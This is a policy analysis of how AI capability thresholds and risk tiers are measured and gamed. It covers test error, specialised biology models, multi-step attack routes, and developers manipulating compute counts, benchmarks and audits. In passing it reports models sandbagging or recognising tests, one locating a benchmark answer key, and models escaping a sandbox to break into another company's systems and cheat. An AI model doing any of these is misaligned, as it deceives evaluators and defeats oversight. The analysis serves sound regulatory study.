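The safety margin should depend on the size of the error. With the same 5-point error, a model whose true cyber score is exactly 60 has an even chance of scoring below a cut-off of 60. Lowering the cut-off to 52 reduces that chance to about 5%. But Model A would then have a more than 99% chance of being placed in level 2, which is tolerable only if that level's duties are light.

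The margin also has to cover progress between tests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that developers can't test constantly, and describes buffers measured in months or effective compute. Developers set the pass mark that far below the dangerous level. If scores rise by 12 points a year and a developer tests every six months, it needs another 6 points of margin. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends measuring ability within a margin of the critical level as well as at it, so that testers can see when a model is approaching that level.

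Repeated testing reduces the error itself. Averaging four independent runs in each area halves the standard deviation to 2.5 points and lowers Model A's chance of wrongly reaching level 2 under the maximum rule from 50% to 9%. Taking the highest of the four runs in each area instead would raise that chance to 94%. Repetition can't correct a fault present in every run, such as a wrong answer key.

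Anthropic's trials of how much its models help with biology show why error ranges matter near a cut-off. Experts working with Claude Opus 4 did 1.82 times as well as those without it, and with Opus 4.5 they did 1.97 times as well, just short of a preset cut-off of 2. Anterola and colleagues point out that the trials were small and the results had no confidence intervals. The differences between 1.82 and 1.97 and between 1.97 and 2 may both be noise.

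One proposal for cyber would trigger safeguards if a model could complete a whole simulated attack on a company network within 100 million tokens. A model meets this test when the lower confidence bound on its success rate is above zero. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%, so it would trigger safeguards. However, with the type of interval the proposal uses, a single success is enough to put the lower bound above zero, so the bound adds no protection against a fluke.

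A regulator worried about misses should look at the upper end of the range. By the same method, zero successes in 10 attempts is compatible with a true success rate as high as 31%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, testers would need 59 failures in a row. At $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on the British cyber range, 59 attempts would cost about $10,000, although failed runs may last longer and cost more. The token budget for each attempt also matters. Success on the simulated network kept rising as models used more tokens, so a model that fails every time with 100 million tokens might succeed with more.

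### When there is no test at the right level

None of these remedies helps if the tests are too easy to reveal the danger. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled what happens when testing has gaps. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and give each part of the scale a detection rate, which is high where there are good tests. Testers take the highest level they detect as their estimate. The model assumes no false alarms, so the estimate can only be too low. The chance of failing to notice that an AI model has crossed a danger threshold is:

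chance of a miss = e^(−D)

Here D is the detection rate added up over every level between the threshold and the AI model's true level. Suppose the threshold is 5 and the true level is 10. With a detection rate of 0.5 at every level, D is 2.5 and the chance of a miss is 8%. If sparser testing lowers the rate to 0.1 above level 6, D is only 0.9 and the chance of a miss rises to about 40%. Quadrupling the detection rate below level 6 would reduce that chance to about 10%. But if the threshold is well above level 6, where there are hardly any tests, the chance of a miss exceeds 80% however good the easier tests are.

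Bova and colleagues chose these rates for illustration, and they acknowledge that real detection rates are hard to infer. They advise splitting a limited budget between tests near the ability of today's best models and much harder tests. If testers spend everything on tests near current ability, they fall further behind as models improve. Spending it all around a distant threshold leaves them unable to see the trend towards it, and they may have no safeguards ready when a model reaches it.

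The highest score can therefore be too high because of random error, as with Model A, or too low because of missing tests. A regulator that adds repeat runs without adding harder tests will correct only the first error and will tend to assign tiers that are too low.

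## What happens when capabilities are uneven

Even with accurate test scores, a regulator has to decide which tier to give a model that is strong in one area and weak in the rest. Every tiering scheme misplaces some of these models, though different schemes misplace different models.

### How uneven current models are

OpenAI tracks how often coding agents finish its researchers' tasks without human help (*Research acceleration*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), from August 1 to October 18 the agents succeeded an estimated 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Both kinds of task fall under AI research in the running example. A single score for that area might be the average,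 52, which is 27 points away from the success rate on either kind of task.

Some of the gap may arise because researchers give agents routine monitoring jobs but unusually hard serving problems. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its comparison over time, in which success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Still, a 54-point gap seems too large for task assignment to explain fully.

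Dangerous capabilities are uneven too. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that AI capabilities have advanced further in cyber than in biology or nuclear weapons because attackers can carry out a whole cyber operation online, and because AI training favours skills whose results are easy to check, such as coding.

Capability is also uneven within biology, because models help more with work on a screen than at a laboratory bench. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites another in which AI made novices about four times as accurate on eight sets of computer-based tasks. But the eight-week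 trial with 153 novices found no significant benefit in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing the sizes of the effects directly, because the studies measured different things, but the difference between digital and physical work is clear enough.

### Small models that specialise in biology

Some of the models with the most uneven capabilities learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes a database of 1,196 biology models released since September 2024, most of them specialised. Where developers report training compute, it ranges from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP, so the largest specialised runs use about a hundredth as much compute as frontier ones.

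The table shows three of the most prominent families. The compute figure for ESM3 comes from its developers, and the other two are rough estimates from the usual formula of 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Family | Largest version | Training compute | Share of the EU's 10^25 threshold | A laboratory result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3 (proteins) | 98 billion parameters | 1.07×10^24 FLOP | 11% | A working fluorescent protein, only 58% identical to the closest known one |
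| Evo 2 (DNA) | 40 billion parameters | about 2.2×10^24 FLOP | 22% | With its predecessor Evo, 16 viable viruses that infect bacteria |
| EDEN (DNA) | 28 billion parameters | about 1.6×10^24 FLOP | 16% | Antimicrobial peptides, 97% of which were active in tests |

None of these results is a weapon. Chan and colleagues found no published case in which researchers used AI to design a new human pathogen from start to finish and confirmed in the laboratory that it worked. CSIS adds that producing the 16 viruses took expert researchers, specially fine-tuned models and extensive screening, and that the team synthesised and tested nearly 300 genomes to find them. A dangerous pathogen would also need other traits, such as the ability to spread between people.

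Nobody has shown that these models are as dangerous in biology as Model B is in cyber, but they are evidence that a model can excel in a narrow field with little compute. Epoch AI thinks the availability and quality of data limit progress on these models more than compute does, so they could also become more dangerous without getting much closer to a compute threshold.

Few of these models have any protection against misuse. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 1.4% of the biology models that are not frontier language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that judged 23% of the best-performing biological tools to have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. These percentages are less precise than they look because they describe few tools. Chan and colleagues say the study assessed 57 tools in detail, which works out to 13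 with high potential for misuse, 8 of them fully open source.

Safeguards can also be easy to undo once a model is open. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers then fine-tuned the model on data from 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to identify variants of the Covid virus that evade immunity.

### How each scheme errs

A compute threshold misses Model B and catches the harmless Model C. The 2023 US order partly addressed specialized models by setting a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for those trained mainly on biological sequences. The largest ESM3 and Evo 2 models would both have exceeded it. But Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* points out a gap for models with a large minority of biological data. Neither that threshold nor the general one of 10^26 FLOP would have covered a model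 trained with 9×10^25 FLOP on data that was 40% biological.

The version of ESM3 that anyone can download has only 1.4 billion parameters and may have been trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) gives ESM3's training compute as 1.07×10^24 FLOP, but this figure appears to belong to the largest version. EvolutionaryScale, which developed ESM3, lists about 10^24 FLOP alongside 98 billion parameters and 771 billion unique tokens. Training the small version on all of that data once would take about 6.5×10^21 FLOP, so it would need more than 15 passes to reach 10^23 FLOP and about 165 to reach 1.07×10^24.

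**Averages and general indexes** classify Model C correctly but hide Model B's cyber score, placing it below Model A, whose scores are even. A protein model may not get a score at all. ESM3 doesn't take questions in human language, so most of the benchmarks in a general index can't be run on it, and a threshold on the index would never apply to it.

The classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is a trigger tied to one area. It should catch Model B and not Model C, but it would miss a model that was dangerous only in biology. Adding a biology test would fix that case, but a model that was dangerous only in another untested area would still be missed.

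**Company frameworks.** A framework can miss a model that is strong in an area the company doesn't track, as Anthropic's February list might miss Model B. A wider gap is that each framework covers only the company that wrote it, while universities produce most of the biology models that Epoch AI found. Only 2.5% of the models in Epoch AI's database have a documented risk assessment, and 60% of those are frontier language models.

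One exception is G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes its framework, in which the company plans separate tests for language models and for models trained on biological and chemical data. G42 acknowledges that it has less research to draw on for evaluating biological design tools.

**Developer size.** Tests of revenue or spending miss Model B if a small company built it, and they catch Model C if its developer is large. A big university might meet a $500 million revenue threshold because of its tuition fees and hospitals, but it would not meet a threshold of $1 billion in AI spending. Size tests would work somewhat better for the 72 models that Epoch AI classes as notable, because companies built a much larger share of those. The question does not arise under most state laws, which apply a size test only after a model has met a compute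 threshold that no specialised biology model comes near.

**The EU's mixed test.** The European Commission can designate a model that falls below 10^25 FLOP, so it could designate Model B, which the threshold misses. But this power covers only general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines say such a model should normally have taken more than 10^23 FLOP to train and be able to "generate language". Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 fails the second condition if "language" means human language, which is how the guidelines seem to use the word. The Commission therefore can't designate ESM3 as a systemic risk, however capable it is, unless it adopts a wider reading of "general-purpose".

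A wider reading has some support. The Act's criteria for designation mention biological sequences as a type of input and output, and one of its recitals lists lower barriers to weapons development as a risk. The guidelines also don't bind the courts. Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission designate ESM3 now and then revise the guidelines, for example by counting a model as general if it can do many different tasks within one field. Amending the Act to let the Commission designate narrow models directly would be more robust but slower.

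A power to designate models directly seems the better fix in the long run. A protein model isn't general-purpose in any ordinary sense, and stretching the term to cover a few dangerous research tools could bring hundreds of harmless ones under the basic duties.

The table lists these errors and includes the maximum rule for comparison. "Right" means the scheme puts the model in a tier that fits its scores.

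| Scheme | Model B (specialist) | Model C (large but weak) | Other models it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP | Miss | False alarm | Biology models, which use far less compute |
| Average or general index | Miss | Right | Models that can't take the tests |
| Trigger for cyber only | Right | Right | Models dangerous only in biology |
| Company framework | Right, if the company tracks cyber | Right | Models from universities and others without a framework |
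| Developer's revenue or spending | Miss, if the developer is small | False alarm, if the developer is large | Dangerous models from universities |
| EU presumption with designation and rebuttal | Miss, unless the Commission designates it | False alarm, unless the developer rebuts it | Models outside the definition of general-purpose |
| Highest score in any tested area | Right | Right | Models dangerous in an untested area |

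### Why steps and routes need different formulas

The maximum rule does well in this table because the dangers are separate, and people misusing a system can pick whichever ability they need. The highest ability should therefore set the tier.

Within a single route to harm, the logic is reversed. An attack on a company's network might require someone to find a flaw, turn it into a working attack, move through the network and avoid detection. The attacker needs all four steps. If each probability below is the chance of completing a step once the earlier ones have succeeded, then:

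chance of completing the route = p1 × p2 × p3 × p4

The next table compares three invented models on such a route.

| Chance of success at each of four steps | Average | Highest | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.1 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The product gives the actual chance of success. The highest score puts the third model first, although it is the least likely to complete the attack. The average also ranks it above the second model, which is more than twice as likely to succeed. The lowest score gives the right order here and is never below the product, so it works as a cautious estimate.

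An average is a poor way to combine scores for either separate dangers or the steps of an attack, because weak areas can hide a dangerous one and strong steps can hide a missing one. One low score pulls down a geometric mean, which makes it unsuitable for combining separate dangers but appropriate for combining steps that an attacker can't skip.

This suggests multiplying within each route and taking the maximum across routes:

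danger = the highest value, over all routes, of (p1 × p2 × … × pn × harm if the route succeeds)

The last term is there because some routes lead to much worse harm than others. When a regulator can estimate the expected harm from each route well, adding up those estimates is still more accurate.

The running example mixes two routes to harm, cyber and biology, with autonomy, which is mainly something that certain routes require. If a person directs Model B through a cyberattack, its cyber score of 90 puts it in level 3. If Model B runs the attack unattended, it also needs autonomy, and its autonomy score of 40 limits that route to level 1. An attacker can choose the first route, so Model B still belongs in level 3. Model A is at level 1 on both routes.

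The same distinction applies inside a single score. Suppose Model B's 90 in cyber is the average of 100 for finding flaws, 100 for exploiting them, 100 for moving through networks and 60 for avoiding detection. Avoiding detection is only at level 2, so the average overstates what the model can do alone. A regulator can account for this by taking the lowest level among the steps in each route, then the highest of those results across routes. This method doesn't treat test scores as probabilities or multiply levels, neither of which would be meaningful.

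### When someone else supplies the missing step

A model's weakness at one step limits the danger only if nobody else can do that step. CSIS compares an attacker's existing resources to rungs already in place on a ladder, and the point at which harm becomes feasible to a gate above them. An expert with a laboratory starts with many more rungs than a novice, so the same model can add the last rung the expert needs while leaving the novice far short of the gate.

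Take the model that succeeds every time at three steps and 10% of the time at the fourth. A novice who can't improve on the model at any step has a 10% chance of success. A specialist who can do the fourth step 90% of the time but each of the others 30% of the time would succeed alone about 2% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9). With the model doing the other three steps, the specialist's chance rises to 90%. A test of the model alone would give 10%, which is right for the novice but far too low for the specialist.

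The step probabilities should therefore describe an attacker using the model, not the model alone. Caputo and colleagues similarly say that risk tiers should trace the causal path to harm and account for what malicious users can do. Chan and colleagues want evaluators to report results separately for different groups of users. That would multiply the work, but testing one group of novices and one group of experts would be enough to reveal the difference in this example.

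Other AI models can also fill the gap. Suppose one model has success rates of 1, 1, 0.1 and 0.1 on the four steps of a route, and a second has 0.1, 0.1, 1 and 1. Either model alone would complete the route 1% of the time, but an attacker who used each for its strong steps would succeed every time. A regulator that tested the models separately would put both in a low tier. Qureshi and colleagues describe a similar risk, warning that a jailbroken language model could give a novice much of the knowledge needed to use ESM3, though not a laboratory or materials.

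Software can direct even some physical steps. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which scripts from OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a 2025 model, directed a laboratory robot that assembled DNA correctly. Someone still had to own the robot and supply the materials, and a step should count as weak because of barriers like these. If a model lacks only knowledge that another public model has, the regulator should treat that step as already solved.

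Testers can test known combinations by giving a model the tools and partner models an attacker would probably use. They can't test every pair, because 1,196 biology models and 20 language models make almost 24,000 pairs, and each new release adds more. It seems sensible to start with the combinations that fill a known gap in a serious route to harm.

### When the steps are not independent

Multiplying the probabilities of success at each step gives the exact chance of completing them all if each probability takes the earlier steps into account. But evaluators usually test the steps separately, and multiplying those results assumes that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. If a model succeeds at each of four steps 90% of the time, its true chance of completing all four could be anywhere from 60%, if the failures never happen together, to 90%, if they always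 do. The product, 66%, is near the bottom of this range.

The estimated risk should be higher when abilities are related. Models that are good at one part of a cyberattack tend to be good at others, and a model that designs new biological sequences can also weaken a later barrier. DNA suppliers often screen orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences, and Chan and colleagues warn that AI can produce sequences that have the same function but look different. Treating design and screening as independent would therefore understate the risk.

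Repeated attempts matter even more. An attacker who has a 10% chance of completing a step and can try it ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming that failures are due to chance. The weak model in the earlier table would then complete its route 65% of the time instead of 10%. Many steps in a cyberattack are easy to repeat, and the attacker can often tell straight away whether they worked. A failed laboratory step may use up weeks of work and scarce materials, so a model's weakness at one step is usually better protection in biology than in cyber. Repeated attempts are less help with avoiding detection, because one failure can end the attack.

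Small measurement errors also build up. If the true success rate at each of four steps is 80% and testers estimate 90%, they will put the chance of completing all four at 66% when it is really 41%. The best remedy is to test the whole route at once, as the British institute did when models attacked a complete simulated network. Such a test includes the links between steps and the model's own retries, though only under the testers' conditions. In biology, a full test could mean making something dangerous, so evaluators must rely on separate steps and harmless substitutes.

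### How much it matters to make several steps easier

ESM3 shows how hard the idea is to apply with real evidence. Qureshi and colleagues describe a biological attack as a chain of seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They are responding to Peppin and colleagues, who they say argued that a biological tool adds meaningfully to real-world risk only if it can change the chain by itself.

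An attacker must succeed at every step, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If ESM3 raised the chance of success at each of four steps from 20% to 30%, the attacker's overall chance would be about five times as high (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5), although no single step had changed much. But if any other required step were impossible for that attacker, the overall chance would still be zero. So modest help with several steps is a serious concern for a well-equipped group but may make no difference to a lone novice.

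Nobody has measured the increase at any of the four steps. Qureshi and colleagues say that their ratings are subjective and that the chain combines getting materials, finding a laboratory and avoiding detection into one step. Those are the obstacles most likely to stop an attacker, so the evidence justifies testing ESM3 but not assigning it to a high tier.

### Routes nobody has listed

Taking the maximum across routes works only for routes that somebody has thought of. In the Hugging Face incident, as CSIS describes it, OpenAI's models were taking a cybersecurity test when they escaped their isolated environment, broke into another company's systems and took information that helped them cheat. A list containing only routes that start with criminals or hostile states would have missed this one, since no human attacker was involved.

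Useful abilities can also be turned into dangerous ones with little effort. Chan and colleagues describe a drug-discovery model that normally avoided toxic molecules. When researchers reversed that objective, the model listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours. Evaluators who tested only the model's intended use would have missed this.

The highest danger among known routes is therefore only a lower bound on a model's danger. Broad measures are still useful because a model with high general ability, or one from a very large training run, is more likely to be capable of something nobody has tested for. That is a good reason to search for new routes even when every known one looks safe. The search would probably be wasted on Model C. But if Model B's one great strength lay in an area nobody had thought to test, neither its compute nor its average score would give anyone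 a reason to look.

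## How thresholds are gamed and what limits it

A model can also land in the wrong tier because its developer wanted it there. Thresholds supply the motive, since a tiny change in a measure can bring a large change in duties. Suppose level 2 obliges a developer to spend $20 million on security and outside testing. If its model scores 61, losing two points would save the whole $20 million, although 59 and 61 describe practically the same model. Leaving conscience aside, gaming pays when:

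cost of gaming + (chance of detection × penalty) < cost of the duties avoided

If complying costs $20 million, gaming costs $1 million, and the regulator detects one case in ten, the penalty has to exceed $190 million before complying is cheaper. If the regulator detects half of all cases, a penalty above $38 million is enough.

### What companies do near a threshold

French companies must meet extra requirements when they reach 50 employees, including a works council with its own budget, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied the tax records of about 200,000 manufacturing firms and found far fewer with 50 employees than with 49. Of the firms with 49 employees, 12% stayed at exactly that size for a second year, compared with 4% of firms with 47. They estimated from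 the distortion in firm sizes that the requirements cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

Many of these firms were bigger than they claimed. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) recounted the employees from payroll records, using the tax form's own definition, and the spike at 49 disappeared. Mistakes in payroll declarations bring heavy fines, but a wrong headcount on the tax return doesn't change the tax bill, so inspectors have little reason to check it. The share of firms that understated their headcount rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms just above it were especially likely to leave out exactly enough employees to report 49.

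Compliance also depended on the false headcount. When a firm's declared size passed 49, its chance of having a works council the next year jumped from about 25% to 60%, but the chance hardly changed when its real size passed 50. The law based the duty to have a council on a different count altogether, but unions and staff could usually see only the declared one. Garicano and colleagues found a fainter drop in the number of firms at 50 employees when using payroll headcounts, so some firms may really have stayed small, though that makes the works council pattern harder to explain.

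European carmakers distorted the measurement itself. From 2007, the EU and its member states began to tie standards and taxes to a car's fuel consumption in a laboratory test. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared the laboratory ratings with the fuel purchases of more than 250,000 Dutch drivers over twelve years. The gap between fuel consumption on the road and in the laboratory was small and fairly stable for cars built before 2007, but it averaged more than 50% for 2014 models. About 65% of the improvement since the policy began appeared only in the laboratory. Carmakers could do much of this without lying, because the test rules left room for tricks such as taping over a car's seams, and the carmakers funded the test facilities.

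In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, car buyers benefited from gaming because it saved carmakers money and kept prices down, so they had little reason to complain. AI customers could be in the same position, because a developer that avoids a higher tier can release its model sooner and charge less for it, while most of the risk falls on other people.

According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen broke the law by selling about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the emissions test and turned the full pollution controls on only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reports that the software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and that examiners found it because of puzzling differences between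 road and laboratory results.

Volkswagen agreed to criminal and civil penalties of $4.3 billion, or about $7,300 a car, on top of other settlements. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road International* (2017) credits strict enforcement, including penalties for misstated fuel economy, with keeping the gap between test and on-road results smaller in the United States than in the EU. The EU had no central authority to impose fines. But Volkswagen cheated for years under American law, which suggests that large penalties deter poorly when nobody compares test results with results on the road.

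Regulators can't look for AI models clustering just below a threshold, as economists did with French firms, because there are too few models. If a regulator expects two new models a year in that range, chance alone would produce five or more in about 5% of years. A genuine gain in efficiency can also put a capable model below a compute threshold. Regulators therefore have to check individual developers, and what they check depends on the measure.

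### Compute: what goes into the count

A developer can lower its compute figure by leaving out some of the training work. California's SB 53 and the July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) make this harder by counting later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications along with the original training run, so relabeling part of the training as "refinement" doesn't lower the figure.

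Neither text clearly counts compute from other models that helped train a new one. Suppose a developer uses 9×10^25 FLOP to train a model and another 5×10^25 to generate the training data with a larger model of its own. The total is above the 10^26 threshold, but the new model's count is below it. A model distilled from a larger one can stay under the threshold in the same way, and New York's law no longer has a separate test for such models. An outsider would struggle to tell whether the developer chose either method to avoid duties or because it worked well.

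So far, the gaming of AI thresholds is feared rather than documented. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists distillation, fine-tuning and splitting training across reporting boundaries as possible ways around a threshold, but presents no cases of developers using them to escape a duty. There is better evidence that compute figures go unchecked. Ansari found that the EU AI Act and the revoked US order both relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of verifying them. French unions had much the same problem with headcounts.

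Cloud companies' billing records are the best check available now, but they cover one provider at a time and leave out a developer's own data centres. Software can also detect AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. It was 95% accurate across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work. Counters built into the chips would be more direct, but Ansari cites an estimate that they need 18 months to four years of development, then four more years to spread widely enough.

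Ansari argues that such hardware should aim to reveal tampering but need not make it impossible. That seems a sensible standard for domestic law, because a regulator that can prove a developer tampered with a counter can fine the developer without knowing the true count.

### Benchmarks: training towards the test and choosing the result

Commercial motives usually push benchmark scores up. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high place on LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, for a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation, but released a different version. Inflating a score like this is bad for customers, but under a capability trigger it would raise the developer's own oversight tier.

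A regulator has some protection because a developer that wants a low score for the regulator and a high one for its customers has to explain the difference, at least on tests of coding or general reasoning. The protection disappears for abilities that nobody advertises, such as knowledge of dangerous viruses. It also disappears where a high score earns lighter treatment, as under Toh and Jain's proposal to give models with good safety evidence wider access. Training a model towards the safety test then helps the developer with both the regulator and its customers, who also like safe models.

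Choosing which result to report takes even less effort than training towards a test. Suppose a model's true score is 62, the cut-off is 60, and random error has a standard deviation of 5 points. A single run falls below the cut-off 34% of the time. If the developer runs the test five times, there is an 88% chance that at least one result falls below the cut-off, and the developer could report that result without inventing anything.

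A regulator can remove this choice by fixing the number of runs in advance and requiring the developer to report every result and test the version it will release. Enforcing these rules requires access to the developer's records, because a report won't show a run that nobody logged. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes that auditors define their own metrics and criteria instead of approving the ones a company has picked.

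Keeping tests unpublished prevents most training on the answers, whether deliberate or accidental. But the tests become less secret with use, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers may be able to see the tasks. To keep them secure, the tester would have to run the model on its own machines, which requires the developer to hand over its most valuable file, the model's weights, or replace the tasks often, which is expensive. Bommasani and colleagues advise regulators to prepare to replace whole metrics as well as adjust their thresholds. Replacement suits a badly compromised benchmark, since lowering its threshold would punish the developers that hadn't trained on it.

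### Dangerous-capability tests: stopping too early

A developer can get a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities by making little effort to draw out what the model can do. The developer can give the model too few attempts or too little time, withhold useful tools, or count refusals as inability. None of this requires a false statement, and to an outsider it looks the same as saving money or lacking experience.

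The effect of testing effort on scores is well documented. Models on the British cyber ranges got further when testers let them use more tokens. How often developers hold back on purpose is much less clear. OpenAI's recent ratings suggest that it did not, since the company chose the higher level in the doubtful cases it disclosed. A developer under more financial pressure might choose the lower one.

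A rule can set a minimum effort in testing, such as a token budget, a set of tools, a version of the model without refusals and a number of days with experts. But the minimum soon becomes the usual amount, and new ways to draw out a model's abilities appear faster than regulators write rules. It would help to require developers to test with at least the tools and budget they offer their best customers, because a company could then weaken its tests only by making its product worse.

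Outside testers have less reason to hold back if the developer doesn't control their income. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a randomised trial with 473 plants. Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent checks showed that 59% did. Auditors placed almost three-quarters of plants just below the limit, where only 19% belonged. They charged about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost 40,000 to do fully, so many had probably skipped some of the measurements.

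For 233 of the plants, the researchers and the state regulator changed the auditors' incentives. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, rechecked a fifth of their readings and, in the second year, added a bonus for accuracy. Auditors became 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed, and the plants cut their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors. Some readings still clustered just below the limit.

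The FRONTIER Act's audit rules are closer to Gujarat's old system. In the July text, a large frontier developer hires its own auditor each year and may pay it, although neither may have a financial interest in the other. For very large developers, the bill adds assessors that need a government licence. They must disclose their funding and can lose the licence if models they verified turn out to lack adequate protection, unless they had warned of the problem. That threat should make them more careful, but they will still want to keep their clients.

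*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that leave them less dependent on the companies they audit. Paying them from a common pool, as in Gujarat, is an obvious candidate. Assigning auditors at random would achieve less in AI while only a handful of organisations can do the work. Rechecking would be easier than it is for emissions, which vary from day to day, because a saved copy of a model stays the same and a second team can repeat the test exactly.

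Even with better incentives, audits cannot yet rule out serious deception by the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out such deception only at the highest. Today's best practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible.

### Developer size: splitting and shrinking

Companies also limit their size to avoid disclosure and audits, which are among the main duties in AI laws. Bernard, Burgstahler and Kaya (2018), in *Size management by European private firms to minimize proprietary costs of disclosure*, studied private firms in 12 countries. They estimate that at least 8% of firms that would otherwise be just above a threshold shrink to avoid publishing an income statement, and at least 4% do so to avoid an audit. The average firm that held down its assets to avoid publishing did so by about 6.5%.

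Onji (2009), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, found that Japanese corporations clustered just below a size threshold after the country introduced a value-added tax in 1989. Large firms were "masquerading" as several small ones by incorporating parts of their business separately.

Nothing comparable is on record for AI laws, and fast growth makes some of these tactics pointless. A developer whose revenue triples every year goes from $400 million to $500 million in about eleven weeks, so it would have to give up a great deal to stay below California's $500 million threshold for long. Most start-ups also want to look large to investors. Splitting is a more realistic worry, because it doesn't have to slow the business down.

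The state laws and the FRONTIER Act all count affiliates together, which is the standard way to stop developers from splitting their business to stay under a threshold. The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate through control exercised "through an intermediary", so, read literally, it might not cover a subsidiary that a developer owns directly. Even a well-drafted rule misses companies that work together under contract without common ownership. One company could train a model for a small fee while another sells it and books the revenue.

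The measurement period also affects how long a company can delay its extra duties by shifting sales. California uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that moves a few million dollars of sales from December to January could put off those duties for a year. The FRONTIER Act uses a 36-month total that developers recalculate each month, so moving the same sales would usually delay the duties by only a month.

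### When the model distorts its own score

A developer can test honestly and still get a false result if the model performs below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised the emissions test, but training can produce similar behaviour in an AI model without anyone intending it.

Models can already recognise some tests. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, guessed that a question came from a benchmark and tracked down the answer key. It was trying to score well, but a model that can tell a test from real use could also do badly on purpose. OpenAI lists this among the risks it is still studying.

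There is no documented case of a model hiding a dangerous ability to stay in a low tier, but it remains a concern. Recognising a test doesn't lower a model's score unless the model acts on that recognition. But it does make any tier that depends on good behaviour during tests less reliable, because the model may behave differently elsewhere. Deliberate underperformance would lower capability scores directly. If Model B, whose true cyber score is 90, did 40% worse than it could, it would score 54 and drop from level 3 to level 1.

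High scores are still informative because a model can't complete a difficult attack by pretending, although it may find a shortcut or look up the answers. A low score might reflect a lack of ability or a lack of effort. A regulator should therefore let a high score raise a model's tier on its own, but ask for supporting evidence before a low score exempts the model.

The supporting evidence could come from disguised tests, from comparing test results with the model's work in ordinary use, or from further training on the task, which may bring out an ability that prompting did not. But testers can't be sure that a disguise has worked, ordinary use contains few attempts to make biological weapons, and further training may teach the model something new.

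Penalties don't deter a model directly, but they can give its developer a reason to search for sandbagging and report it, provided the law punishes developers for failing to look and not for finding it. The FRONTIER Act's list of critical safety incidents includes a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, when the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July text excludes deception that an evaluation was designed to provoke. It might cover a model that hid its abilities during a routine test, but the wording is unclear.

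### Whether several measures make gaming harder

Adding measures makes gaming harder if any one of them can trigger the duties, and easier if the duties apply only when all of them are met. Suppose a developer has a 50% chance of defeating any single measure without detection, and defeating one doesn't change its chance of defeating another. With two measures, it escapes the duties 25% of the time if either can trigger them, and 75% of the time if the law requires both.

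The formula for combining scores matters in the same way. The table shows the smallest distortion that would drop a model to level 1 if its true score is 62 in all four areas, which puts it just inside level 2.

| Rule for level 2 | Smallest distortion needed |
|---|---|
| At least 60 in any area (the maximum rule) | 3 points off all four scores |
| At least 60 in two or more areas | 3 points off three scores |
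| An average of at least 60 | 9 points in total, from any area |
| At least 60 in every area | 3 points off one score |

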